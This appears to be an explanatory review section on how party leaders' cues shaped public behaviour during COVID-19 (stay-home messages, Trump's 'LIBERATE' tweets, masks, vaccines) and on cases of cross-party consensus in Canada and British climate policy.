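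Democratic counties responded more to Republican governors than to Democratic ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had simply obeyed their own party and resisted the other. Grossman and colleagues think this happened because the message was unexpected. Democrats knew that Trump and much of the conservative media were playing down the virus, so a Republican governor who asked people to stay home was a counter-stereotypical messenger, someone who takes the opposite position from the one the audience expects of their party. Democrats could reasonably conclude from a Republican's concern that the threat was serious.

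Timing might explain part of the result. Republican governors tended to speak later, when Democrats had already heard weeks of warnings from their own side and may have been ready to act on any official signal. Democratic counties in Republican states are also often urban, and more people in cities can work from home. The researchers adjusted for local restrictions and allowed the response to vary with income, population density and the share of people working in retail, services and manufacturing, which made little difference.

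Republicans showed no sign of a backlash either. In a county that Trump had won by about 30 points, the message added an estimated 13 minutes under a Democratic governor and 9 under a Republican one. The smallest responses were in very conservative counties with Republican governors, where the governor's message conflicted with the president's. In March 2020, many Republicans were apparently still willing to take health advice from a Democrat.

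### Democrats and the schools

These results show that Democrats responded to cues too, though the cue supported what Democratic leaders were already recommending. The argument over reopening schools that summer is a more awkward example for Democrats. In late June, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, urged schools to aim for in-person classes in the fall. On July 6, the same month he endorsed masks, Trump tweeted that schools must open. Democrats were generally warier of reopening than Republicans, even though the doctors' advice gave them a nonpartisan reason to support it.

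This may have been a reaction against Trump, as many people have thought, but in the same weeks teachers' unions and Democratic politicians were also raising objections, and infections were rising quickly in much of the country. The timing doesn't show whether people were reacting against Trump, following allies they trusted, or responding to the virus. The evidence from governors' messages is much stronger, because it compares places that had received the cue with places that had not yet.

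### Trump's "LIBERATE" tweets

On April 14, 2020, Trump said he liked some Democratic governors. On April 16, his administration issued guidelines that let governors decide how to lift restrictions. The next day he told his more than 80 million Twitter followers to "LIBERATE MICHIGAN," "LIBERATE MINNESOTA" and "LIBERATE VIRGINIA." All three states had Democratic governors and were under stay-at-home orders.

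Dickson and Hobolt (2024) used this reversal in *Elite Cues and Noncompliance* to test whether a leader's cue could get people to break rules at some risk to their own health. The cue clearly reached the states it targeted. Over the following week, Minnesota had the highest rate of Google searches for "liberate" of any state, followed by Michigan and Virginia.

Dickson and Hobolt compared the three states with others that were under statewide stay-at-home orders throughout the period. If movement rose by 5 points in Republican counties in Michigan and by 3 points in Republican counties elsewhere, difference-in-differences would attribute the extra 2 points to the tweets. This is valid only if movement would have changed by the same amount in both places without the tweets. The researchers used a statistical method that predicts each county's movement from patterns across all the other states,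 rather than taking a simple average of those states.

They measured movement with location data from the Facebook app, relative to a pre-lockdown baseline. The table shows the estimated effect of the tweets, in percentage points, averaged over April 17 to April 23.

| Counties in the three states | Movement | Share of people staying in one place all day |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.7 | −0.8 |
| Republican-majority | +2.2 | −1.0 |
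| Democratic-majority | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Dickson and Hobolt compared Republican and Democratic counties only with others of the same party. Neither estimate for Democratic counties is statistically distinguishable from zero. When they compared the three states only with others that had Democratic governors, the overall results were almost the same, so a general rebellion against Democratic governors is unlikely to explain them.

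The effect rose and fell sharply over the days averaged. In Republican counties, movement did not change on the day of the tweets, but it was 1.6 points higher than expected the next day and 5.7 points higher on April 21. The share of people staying in one place was 2.1 points lower than expected on April 21. On April 22 and 23, there was no clear effect on either measure.

However, the gap may have closed without people in the three states going back to staying home, because movement in Republican counties elsewhere appears to have risen around April 22. If people there were responding to the same tweets a few days late, or copying what they saw in Michigan, the tweets influenced people in more places, and for longer, than the estimates suggest. But people there might also have been moving more for unrelated reasons.

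### How convincing is the movement result?

The study's supplementary checks make its main result look less secure. When Dickson and Hobolt repeated the analysis with Google's location data, trips to shops and recreation rose in Democratic counties (1.3 points) as well as Republican ones (1.9). A combined measure of all trips rose more in Democratic counties. When they applied one of their alternative methods to the Facebook data, staying home also declined by about the same amount in both groups of counties. The evidence that people in the three states moved around more is stronger than the evidence that only Republicans did.

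They also looked at 49 other occasions in April 2020 when Trump mentioned a state on Twitter without calling for its liberation. These tweets should not have affected movement, so about two or three of the 49 estimates should be statistically significant by chance, but thirteen were. Eight of the 49 were also larger, in either direction, than the 1.7-point effect for all counties in the three states Trump called to liberate. These tests covered one state at a time, which makes them noisier, but they suggest that ordinary differences between states can easily look like the effect of a tweet. Weather could be one source of these differences, and the movement estimates don't adjust for it.

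Trump may also have picked states where resistance was already growing. The researchers found that protests, arrests, movement and COVID-19 cases in the previous week did not predict which states he named. But their models match the choice of states perfectly and give each factor an estimate of exactly zero, so the test probably could not have detected a link. The timing of protests is more reassuring, because protests in the three states increased on April 22, after movement had peaked.

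The tweets probably increased movement in the three states for a few days. The result in Republican counties appears with several methods and is too large on April 21 to dismiss easily. It is much less certain how large the effect was and whether Democrats were unaffected.

### Arrests, and race as a stand-in for party

Dickson and Hobolt also examined FBI records of arrests for assault, disorderly conduct and vandalism, reasoning that a call to defy the authorities might encourage other kinds of disorder. Arrests of white people for these crimes rose by about 0.32 per million a day relative to other states, or roughly 7% of the average rate. The rise was clearest on April 19. They found no such increase in arrests of Black or Asian people.

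The records don't include anyone's party, so the study uses race as a stand-in, which Dickson and Hobolt call "an admittedly crude measure". Trump won 54% of white voters in 2016, compared with 28% of Hispanic voters and 6% of Black voters. But almost half of white voters didn't vote for him, and a rise in arrests of white people could have come from Republicans, Democrats or people who never vote.

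Arrests also depend on what the police do, and many assaults are family quarrels with no connection to politics. The result also depends on the start date. The tweets went out after 4 p.m. on April 17, so the analysis starts on April 18. If it starts a day earlier, the estimate falls to 0.23 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.139), although a footnote in the article says it is. Because the tweets targeted only three states and the effect is concentrated on a single day, this is weak evidence that the tweets led to crime, and even weaker evidence that they led Republicans to commit it.

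### Outbreaks, jobs and distrust

Gadarian and colleagues found the same party differences after adjusting for cases and deaths in each person's county, and these local figures did not predict any of the 38 answers. The adjustment was needed because the early outbreaks hit large cities hardest and most large cities vote Democratic, so Democrats might have been more careful simply because they were in more danger. It may have missed some of that danger, since testing was scarce in March and official counts were a poor measure. The division in Congress is harder to explain by local danger, since it peaked more than two weeks before anyone identified community spread in the United States.

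In Barbalat and Franck (2022), *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility during the first period*, Republican partisanship was associated with less movement as deaths increased, but with more movement as restrictions became stricter and as time passed. These are only correlations, but they suggest that Republicans responded to the growing danger and objected more to government rules than to caution itself. Aversion to regulation similarly made some conservatives receptive to doubts about climate change.

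Differences in work and income seem to explain little of the party gap, even though it is easier to stay home with a laptop job than with a warehouse job. In the March survey, people earning $150,000 were only 2 points more likely to quarantine themselves than people earning $50,000, compared with the 12-point difference between Democrats and Republicans. Changing travel plans was the exception, with a 15-point difference by income and a 6-point difference by party, presumably because richer people had more trips to cancel. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a survey of 6,383 adults in which party was a better predictor than job or wage loss of how threatened people felt and whether they supported restrictions.

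Before the pandemic, the two parties' supporters had almost equal confidence in medicine and differed only modestly over science, which counts against the alternative explanation that Republicans started with less trust in the people giving advice. Gadarian and colleagues also note that Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, when Barack Obama was president, so Republicans are probably not always more relaxed about disease. The comparison is imperfect because Ebola was a foreign threat that barely reached the United States, and closing the border was an obvious remedy. Republicans were also more supportive of travel restrictions in 2020.

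*Mobility and Elite Cues* (2020), by James Bisbee and Diana Da In Lee, found that people in Republican-leaning counties were more likely to stay home when Trump took the virus seriously. He may have sounded more serious when the news was worse, so people could have been responding to the news. The paper therefore compared how well his statements and the facts of the outbreak predicted behavior, and his statements still played a significant part, especially in Republican counties. Fixed differences between the parties' supporters, such as density, jobs and long-standing levels of trust, would not produce this pattern because they don't change from week to week, whereas Trump's tone often did.

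### Partisan television

Conservative television may have influenced Republicans as much as politicians did. Gadarian and colleagues found that the party differences remained after they adjusted for people's use of right-wing news, and were not generally larger among people who used it. But they grouped right-wing sources together in their measure, and those sources did not all take the same position.

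Even Fox News hosts disagreed about the virus. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about it from early February, while Sean Hannity at first dismissed the risk. Dickson and Hobolt cite a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, which found more cases and deaths in counties where people watched Hannity more relative to Carlson. Both hosts had conservative audiences on the same channel, so what they told viewers is a more likely explanation for the difference than a general conservative distrust of experts.

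## How did vaccines become partisan, and can leaders reverse such a divide?

Before the pandemic, Democrats and Republicans got vaccinated at roughly equal rates, according to polls cited in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023). By October 2021, 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had taken a COVID-19 vaccine. Yet a Republican president, whose administration had paid to speed up the vaccines' development, later recommended them. Vaccines are therefore a good test of whether a leader can close an existing gap among voters.

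Trump had not always recommended vaccines. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes two small studies from just after the 2016 election. In the first, a survey of 518 voters, Trump voters were more hesitant about vaccines than other voters. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In the second, Trump supporters became more hesitant after reading his anti-vaccine tweets, while a control group read his tweets about golf. Neither sample was representative, but the results suggest that four years before COVID-19, Trump could already influence his supporters' views of vaccines, even though he didn't talk about them very often.

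### The HPV dispute

In 2006, federal regulators approved a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Several states considered requiring it for middle-school girls. Conservative religious groups objected that a requirement would condone premarital sex and override parents' rights. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered one in 2007, but the state legislature revoked it. Four years later, Michele Bachmann attacked Perry over the order when both were seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Because Republicans were fighting one another as well as Democrats, voters had no simple pair of party positions to follow.

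Fowler and Gollust (2015), in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, found that news coverage of the vaccine was not political at first. But once reporters began to feature arguments between politicians, they kept doing so, even after states had moved on to less controversial measures such as educating the public. Reporters covering measles outbreaks in early 2015 still mentioned Perry and Bachmann, according to the researchers' summary for The Society Pages (2015). Similarly, the number of stories about new breast cancer screening guidelines in 2009 fell within a week, but six in ten of the later ones featured a political dispute.

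People in states with more politicized coverage were less supportive of HPV vaccine requirements and state immunization programs, and had less confidence in doctors and the government. Those states may have had more skeptical residents to begin with, so Fowler and Gollust also ran an experiment. Among people who had probably missed the real dispute, reading about political conflict clearly reduced confidence in doctors, but there was only marginal evidence that it reduced support for immunization programs. *Controversy undermines support for state mandates on the human papillomavirus vaccine* (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which telling people that HPV requirements were controversial reduced their support for the requirements but not for immunization in general.

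The HPV dispute therefore did limited damage to other vaccines. It also lowered support without clearly dividing Democrats from Republicans, as one would expect when the cues are muddled.

### Democrats' doubts before the election

In May and June 2020, months before a COVID-19 vaccine existed, people's intentions to take one were already strongly associated with their party (*Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?*). Gallup then repeatedly asked Americans whether they would take a vaccine if regulators approved it. The table shows the share who said yes.

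| 2020 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | 78% | 37% | 41 |
| September | 53% | 49% | 4 |
| November | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| December | 83% | 45% | 38 |

The gap almost vanished in September, mostly because Democrats' willingness to be vaccinated fell by 25 points, while Republicans' rose by 12. Early that month, Trump said that a vaccine could be ready before Election Day. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take one on Trump's advice alone, and raised concerns about political interference in the approval process. Gallup also points to news that the drug company AstraZeneca had halted its trials because of participants' adverse reactions. That news could have frightened people in either party, so it doesn't explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

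The polls can't separate Trump's influence from Harris's, but an experiment the following month isolated his. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 15,000 Americans how likely they would be to take a safe, effective vaccine that had gone through fast-track approval. They randomly varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the share likely to take the vaccine by 9 points overall, making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared.

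Democrats could therefore react against the other party's leader, just as Merkley and Stecula found Republicans did on climate change. Their reaction may have been reasoned, because someone who feared that the White House was rushing the approval could reasonably see the president's enthusiasm as a warning sign and Fauci's agreement as reassurance.

By December, Democrats were more willing to get vaccinated than they had been in August. Trump had lost the election, and the first companies had published good trial results. Democrats had worried that a vaccine would be rushed out to win the election. That could no longer happen, so nobody had to persuade them to abandon a party position.

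### The Republican gap

Republicans' reluctance lasted much longer. In early 2021, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they had taken the vaccine or intended to (Axios, *Vaccine hesitancy drops, but with partisan divide*, 2021).

The change of president seems to have widened the gap. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Politics in Public Health*, compared states and counties before and after Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20, 2021. Over the following month, the share of people refusing the vaccine fell in almost every state, by more than 8 points in California but only about 3 in Texas. On average, refusal fell 0.056 points less for each extra point in Trump's 2020 margin. The drop would therefore be about 1.1 points smaller in a state Trump had won by 20 points than in an evenly divided one.

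Vaccination records for people aged 65 and over show a similar pattern. After Biden's inauguration, each extra percentage point in Trump's margin in a county was associated with a daily vaccination rate almost 0.9% lower than the earlier relationship between margin and vaccination would predict. There was no such trend in the weeks before. The estimate adjusts for vaccine supply and local infections, but the new administration changed vaccination policy as well as who was promoting the vaccine, so the policy could explain some of the difference. Republicans may have distrusted Biden's message, or Democrats may have responded to it more.

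Opinion on the economy often reverses when the presidency changes hands. Between October 2016 and February 2017, Gallup's measure of economic confidence rose by 73 points among Republicans and fell by 23 among Democrats. But Democrats were more willing than Republicans to get vaccinated under both Trump (even in September 2020) and Biden. So some of the gap must have come from something other than which party held the White House, such as the greater fear of the virus that Democrats had reported since March 2020.

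Republican politicians also gave their voters mixed signals. According to *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), many of them played down the disease and repeated false claims about the vaccines, while Trump did little to publicize his support for them after he left office. His near silence may have mattered a great deal. Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), two of the researchers who ran the March 2020 survey, interviewed the same Americans six times during the pandemic. They found that party differences in health behavior grew rapidly in the early months, and that support for or opposition to Trump accounted for almost all of those differences.

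In late October 2021, 27% of American adults were still unvaccinated, and 60% of those were Republicans. Early that fall, COVID-19 death rates in counties that had voted heavily for Trump were nearly three times those in counties that had voted heavily for Biden. Some of that difference may be due to older populations or worse access to hospitals, but a large part was probably due to lower vaccination rates.

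### From COVID-19 to childhood vaccines

Unlike the HPV dispute, the COVID-19 dispute spread to other vaccines. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* (2024) compares surveys from before and after COVID-19 arrived. Liberals became more favorable to the vaccines against flu, chickenpox, HPV, and measles, mumps and rubella, while conservatives became less favorable. Most of these vaccines had been in use for decades, so new medical evidence is unlikely to explain why opinions moved in opposite directions. Motta also notes polls in which Republicans had become less likely than Democrats to take other vaccines.

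Support for requiring childhood vaccines in schools fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, to 70–74%, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic changed attitudes toward mandating childhood vaccinations*. The decline was concentrated among Republicans and Republican leaners. Views on vaccine safety did not divide by party in the same way. Many Republicans seem to have turned against mandates more than against the vaccines themselves, much as they had objected more to pandemic restrictions than to caution.

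Surveys since then differ widely on how much support remains. In one poll, reported by The 19th, 79% of adults supported childhood vaccine requirements. In another, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% wanted their state to require vaccination for school attendance, and Democrats were much more supportive than Republicans. Medical Economics reports that the Annenberg researchers also found growing support for letting parents opt out for religious, medical or philosophical reasons. A 27-point gap between two national samples probably comes mostly from differences in the questions. Someone who favors a requirement may also favor exemptions from it, so a pollster who mentions exemptions will find less support for a strict rule.

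Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent longtime critic of vaccines, became Trump's health secretary in February 2025. Support for school requirements had already fallen by 2023, so he can't have caused that fall as secretary. He wasn't an obvious Republican cue before then either, since he began his 2024 presidential campaign as a Democrat. He may well have deepened the division since taking office, because his doubts now come with the authority of a Republican administration. They could also make Democrats keener on vaccines, which would widen the gap even if no Republican changed their mind. To measure his influence, researchers would need to have asked the same people the same questions before and after his appointment. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of his statements from the effects of measles outbreaks and changes in official advice.

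### Trump as a messenger for the vaccine

By 2021, researchers had good reason to think Trump might persuade people to get vaccinated when doctors couldn't. In a survey that August and September, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans said they had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine. Only 23% said the same about their own doctor, down from 35% in the spring, and 11% about the scientific community.

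In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues tested whether politicians' endorsements of the vaccine affected unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse it reported vaccination intentions about 7% higher than those who saw Democratic politicians endorse it, and about 6% higher than a control group. They were also more likely to think that Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, which may explain the effect.

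In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of a public health expert presenting five facts, or neither. Focus groups had suggested that the best approach was the expert video, which kept politics out of it. Among those who saw Trump, the odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to take the vaccine were 85% higher than in the control group. If 20% of the people in the control group who chose one of those two answers had said yes, the equivalent figure after the Trump video would be about 32%. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

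Baxter-King and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a larger sample. In March and April 2021, they repeated their endorsement experiment with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. None of the eight endorsements, including Trump's, clearly increased willingness to get vaccinated. Biden's lowered it by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11, and neither effect varied much by party. People may need to see an unexpected endorsement before they believe it, and these participants read only a few words saying who had endorsed the vaccine, whereas Robertson and colleagues' participants watched Trump make the case himself.

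These experiments measured intentions, and many people who say they will get a shot never do. Larsen and colleagues tested whether Trump could change what people did. They made a 27-second advertisement out of news clips, mostly from Fox stations, in which Trump said he would recommend the vaccine to "a lot of people that don't want to get it," many of whom had voted for him. They spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube from October 14 to 31, 2021. Like the Republican governors who asked people to stay home, Trump and Fox News were counter-stereotypical messengers.

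The researchers chose 2,168 counties where fewer than half of residents were fully vaccinated and randomly selected half to receive the advertisement. About 6 million people saw it, on average about twice each. The researchers compared the growth in first doses between the 1,014 treated and 1,018 control counties with usable data.

The advertisement led to an estimated 103 more first doses in the average treated county, or 104,036 across all treated counties. That is about one for each dollar spent, which would be far cheaper than the $24 per extra vaccination in a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated. However, the estimate is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.097 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.19. The usual 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 52,000 fewer vaccinations to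 260,000 more.

There are other reasons for doubt. The researchers realized only after the campaign that they needed to allow for faster growth in larger counties, so their main analysis departs from the one they had registered in advance. When they measured vaccination as a share of the population and gave larger counties more weight, the result was not significant even by their more lenient standard. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An extra 104,036 vaccinations would mean that the advertisement persuaded about 1.7% of everyone who saw it, including those who had already taken the vaccine, even though only 12% of viewings lasted to the end. Larsen and colleagues cite a review of 40 field experiments on political advertising in which the average effect was zero.

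The advertisement probably increased vaccinations, and it cost so little that even a much smaller effect would have justified the expense. The evidence that Trump was the reason is weaker, because the control counties saw no advertisement. One featuring an ordinary doctor might have worked just as well.

### The Lone Ranger interview

The best evidence that Trump could change his supporters' behavior comes from masks. For months he had said that he wouldn't wear one. Then, in a television interview on July 1, 2020, he said that masks were a good idea and that he had liked how he looked in his. *When Political Pivots Shift Behaviors but Not Beliefs* (Konechni 2026, *American Sociological Review*) uses this sudden change to measure how much his cue mattered.

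The data came from a panel of more than 5,100 people who answered questions about every two weeks, including whether they had worn a mask in the previous seven days. Some happened to answer just before the interview and others just after it. Comparing the two groups directly could be misleading, because cautious people might also answer surveys more promptly. Konechni therefore used fixed effects, which compare each person's answers with their own answers at other times. This controls for traits that don't change over a few weeks, such as education or a generally careful nature.

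Konechni could then compare the change among people who answered just after the interview with the change among those who answered just before it, as in a difference-in-differences study. The two groups had been changing at the same rate before the interview, and tests that replaced the interview date with random dates rarely found a jump as large.

*Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior but not their medical beliefs* (Petrova 2026) reports that mask use rose by 5 percentage points among Republicans after the pivot and did not change among Democrats. This closed about 40% of the gap between the parties, which implies that the gap shrank from roughly 12 points to 7 or 8. It was one of the sharpest convergences in the two parties' behavior during the pandemic. But Republicans were no more likely than before to say that masks were effective.

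Republicans probably weren't just saying they wore masks to show that they agreed with Trump, since they could just as easily have told the interviewer that masks work, and they did not. A more serious problem is that on July 2, the day after Trump's interview, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered people to wear masks in public. Texas was one of the places where infections were rising fastest, which is where the effect was strongest. Tests using made-up events on other dates can't rule out the influence of a real event on almost the same date. An order would also explain why behavior changed but beliefs did not, since people can obey a rule that they think is pointless. Abbott's order covered only one state, so it is unlikely to account for the whole national increase, but the 5 points may include the effects of several Republican leaders changing course at about the same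 time.

If the change in behavior was real, it shows that supporters can follow a leader without being persuaded of anything. They may have taken Trump's remark to mean that they could wear a mask without looking like Democrats. This fits Van Boven and Sherman's argument that politicians influence voters by signaling what others in their party think.

### How long a reversal lasts

A habit that depends on a leader's approval is easy to lose, and Trump did not stick to his new position on masks. He mocked Biden for wearing one in their first debate that September, and in October he took off his own in front of the cameras when he returned from the hospital after catching COVID-19. By September 2021, the parties were far apart on masks again. In one of Baxter-King and colleagues' later experiments, support for everyone wearing masks in indoor public places fell by about 5 points with each step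 along a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, a difference of about 32 points between the two ends. The experiment measured opinion about a rule rather than mask use, so it doesn't prove that the July increase faded, but that increase clearly didn't lead to lasting agreement.

Vaccination is different because people need to be persuaded only once. A Republican who took the vaccine in October 2021 because of a YouTube advertisement stayed vaccinated even if she changed her mind a week later. A cue that changes opinion only briefly can therefore have a permanent result when the behavior is a single act. The advantage shrinks when people need boosters.

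Trump also met open resistance over boosters. Crowds of his strongest supporters booed him loudly when he endorsed vaccines and booster shots at events in the fall of 2021. The advertisement also seems to have been least effective where he was most popular. Its estimated effect was 259 vaccinations per county larger in counties where Trump's vote share was below 69.4% than in counties where it was higher, and there was little sign that it worked at all in the higher-share counties.

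This is easier to explain with Zaller's model than by assuming that supporters simply do what their leader says. By late 2021, committed conservatives had spent a year hearing doubts about the vaccines from politicians, television hosts and friends. One more message, even from Trump, added little to what they already believed. Many of those who would follow his advice had probably been vaccinated by then, leaving those who were hardest to persuade. Masks, by contrast, had been an issue for only about three months when Trump endorsed them, so his supporters had had less time to make up their minds.

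The two cases also differ in that Trump was president in July 2020 but out of office in 2021, and that trying on a mask is easier than accepting an injection. But if timing was even part of the reason, a leader who helps divide the public, or lets others do it, may not be able to undo that later. A leader who gets booed for trying also has a strong incentive to drop the issue.

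## Why do some new issues stay out of party conflict?

Researchers have studied climate change and COVID-19 closely, in part because both divided the parties. Looking only at such issues can make something that happens on many issues look like the cause of division. Suppose 100 new issues arise, ten of them come to divide voters, and party leaders took opposing sides on all ten. To someone who studied only those ten, disagreement among leaders would look like a reliable cause of division. But if leaders also took opposing sides on 40 of the other 90 issues, only a fifth of their disagreements spread to the public.

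A fairer comparison needs cases in which the parties could easily have divided but didn't, at least for a time. Three useful ones are Canada's response to COVID-19 in early 2020, British climate policy after 2008, and the first AI laws in American states. They can show whether a supposed condition for agreement is necessary and, because the agreement later weakened in all three, whether it is sufficient. Because the cases were chosen for their agreement, they can't show how common agreement is.

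### Canada in early 2020

COVID-19 reached Canada and the United States at almost the same time, but Canadian politicians did not divide over it. For *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Eric Merkley and colleagues collected 33,142 tweets from 292 members of parliament and read all 1,260 that mentioned the virus. Up to late March, members of the governing Liberals, the Conservatives and the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) urged distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions. None of them spread misinformation, such as the claim that the virus was no more dangerous than flu.

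The public seemed united too. In 87 municipalities, the Conservative vote share in 2015 did not predict how often people searched Google for "coronavirus" in March, while income, education and population density did. Merkley and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 Canadians between April 2 and 6. After they adjusted for ideology and demographics, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much distancing they reported. But consistently left-wing people rated the threat higher, at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, than consistently right-wing people, at 0.71.

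*Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship* (Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden, 2020) found less unity in surveys of 9,889 Canadians and 1,009 Americans from about the same weeks.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about COVID-19 | 57% | 43% | 46% | 39% |
| Very or extremely confident in the federal government's ability to protect people | 33% | 69% | 49% | 15% |
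| Average share of 22 precautions taken | 46% | 43% | 63% | 59% |

The partisan gap in concern about the virus was half as large in Canada as in the United States, as we would expect when leaders agree. But the gap in confidence in the government was almost the same, at 34 points compared with 36. Canadians could agree that the virus was dangerous and still divide by party over how the government handled it.

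The two Canadian studies conflict less than they seem to. Pickup and colleagues adjusted for demographics but not for ideology. If Conservatives worried less because they were more right-wing, only Pickup and colleagues' figures would count this as a party difference, not Merkley and colleagues'. A modest gap may have come from people's values without any cue from politicians.

The figures for precautions fit the elite-cue explanation less well, because the gap was about as small in the United States, where leaders disagreed. But these figures are averages over 22 precautions, and the gap may be larger for a few of them, as Gadarian and colleagues' results suggest.

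Canada's agreement did not depend on friendly relations between the parties. *Mass Polarization in Canada* (Merkley, 2023) reports that the average gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards its main opponent grew from 20 degrees in 1988 to 44 in 2019, about as wide as the American gap. Party supporters had also moved apart on all six policy questions that the Canadian Election Study asked between 1993 and 2015.

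### How the Canadian consensus ended

By the end of 2020, supporters of different parties were talking about the pandemic differently. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yang, Imouza and colleagues, 2026) analyzed millions of tweets from Canada and the United States, posted between October 2020 and early January 2021. It used a language model to measure how far apart left-leaning and right-leaning users were when they wrote about lockdowns, masks and vaccines. Users were more divided in conservative regions of both countries, and this pattern was stronger in the United States. The study has no figures for the spring, so it can't show when Canadians began to diverge. Twitter users also follow politics more than most people do.

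Politicians divided openly over vaccine mandates. In October 2021, the federal government announced that it would require vaccination for public servants, airline and rail workers, and passengers. Early the next year, truckers and other protesters blockaded parts of Ottawa in what they called the Freedom Convoy. In February 2022, the Conservatives proposed a motion calling for a plan to end all federal mandates and restrictions. Parliament rejected it by 185 votes to 151, so the Conservatives had some support from outside their party (CTV News, *MPs defeat Conservative motion calling for federal plan to end vaccine mandates*). When they called in March for an immediate end to the mandates, a Liberal member said they stood alone (openparliament.ca). Only Conservatives voted for a later bill to ban such mandates, which lost by 205 to 114 (CTV News, *Poilievre-backed anti-COVID-19 vaccine mandate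 bill fails to pass House*).

The consensus among politicians therefore lasted two years at most. In a July 2022 poll, 73% of Liberals and 28% of Conservatives wanted to bring back mask mandates (Angus Reid Institute, 2022). That 45-point gap is as wide as some American gaps over climate change. Among supporters of the People's Party, a small party to the right of the Conservatives that campaigned against restrictions, 3% wanted the mandates back.

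Majority opinion does not fully explain the Conservatives' position. About four in five Canadians still supported a vaccine mandate for health workers in January 2022, according to McMaster University's *Majority of Canadians disagree with ‘freedom convoy’ on vaccine mandates and lockdowns*. But strong support for vaccine certificates fell from 66% in November 2021 to 43% in March 2022, while strong opposition rose only from 16% to 21%, according to *Public attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccine mandates and vaccine certificates in Canada* (Zhu, Hawken and colleagues, 2024). The Conservatives had more reason to worry about a committed minority, because those voters had another party to turn to. Pierre Poilievre embraced the convoy during his campaign for the Conservative leadership, which he won later in 2022.

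### Britain's climate consensus

British politicians agreed about climate change for much longer. David Cameron, who became leader of the opposition Conservatives in December 2005, made the environment central to his effort to show centrist voters that the party had changed. In September 2006 he joined the campaign group Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate law, and the Labour government promised one two months later. The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

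Labour and the Conservatives were competing to look greener when Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, so neither gained by opposing it. The act's design also helped, because its target was set for 2050, long after most of the politicians voting for it would have retired. It created an independent Climate Change Committee to advise on five-year emissions limits, which let ministers present unwelcome steps as expert advice. Britain also had few coal miners left by then, so no large industry had an obvious reason to finance resistance as American fossil fuel companies did.

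The parties still disagreed about how to cut emissions. Many of the Conservatives' rural supporters disliked onshore wind farms, and in 2015 a Conservative government moved to end subsidies for new ones, but it did not change the Act. In 2019, Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country emits. The Commons approved the change without a vote.

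The agreement weakened once the next steps affected people's cars and boilers. In July 2023, the Conservatives narrowly held a seat on the edge of London after campaigning against a charge on older, more polluting vehicles. Two months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. The Conservatives lost power in 2024, partly because many of their voters left for Reform UK, a party to their right that wanted to abandon net zero. In March 2025, their new leader, Kemi Badenoch, called net zero by 2050 impossible, and in October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Theresa May publicly criticized the pledge.

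Leaders seem to have moved before voters when the consensus formed. Conservative voters were not demanding a climate law when Cameron called for one, and they remained less worried about the climate than Labour voters throughout the time the parties agreed. But that gap did not grow as wide as the one between Republican and Democratic voters in the United States. Agreement between the main parties probably helped to limit it, as Tesler's comparison of countries suggests.

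It is less clear whether leaders or voters moved first when the consensus on net zero broke down. Badenoch made her pledge after the party had lost voters to Reform, which suggests she was following voters. But immigration mattered far more than climate to most people who switched, and they may have turned against net zero because Reform's politicians did. A panel that interviewed the same Conservative voters before Sunak's announcement and after Badenoch's pledge could distinguish these possibilities. If opposition had already risen before either leader spoke, the leaders were probably following voters.

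British Conservatives also show that a right-wing party need not end up on the skeptical side. In the fall of 2021, American Republicans were far less likely than Democrats to have taken a COVID-19 vaccine. *Partisanship and Covid-19 vaccination in the UK* reports that Conservative voters in Britain were more likely than others to have taken one by then. Much of the difference reflected their age and circumstances. After adjustment for these, their odds of being vaccinated were still about 37% higher, though the true difference could be close to zero. Their party was in government and running the vaccination program.

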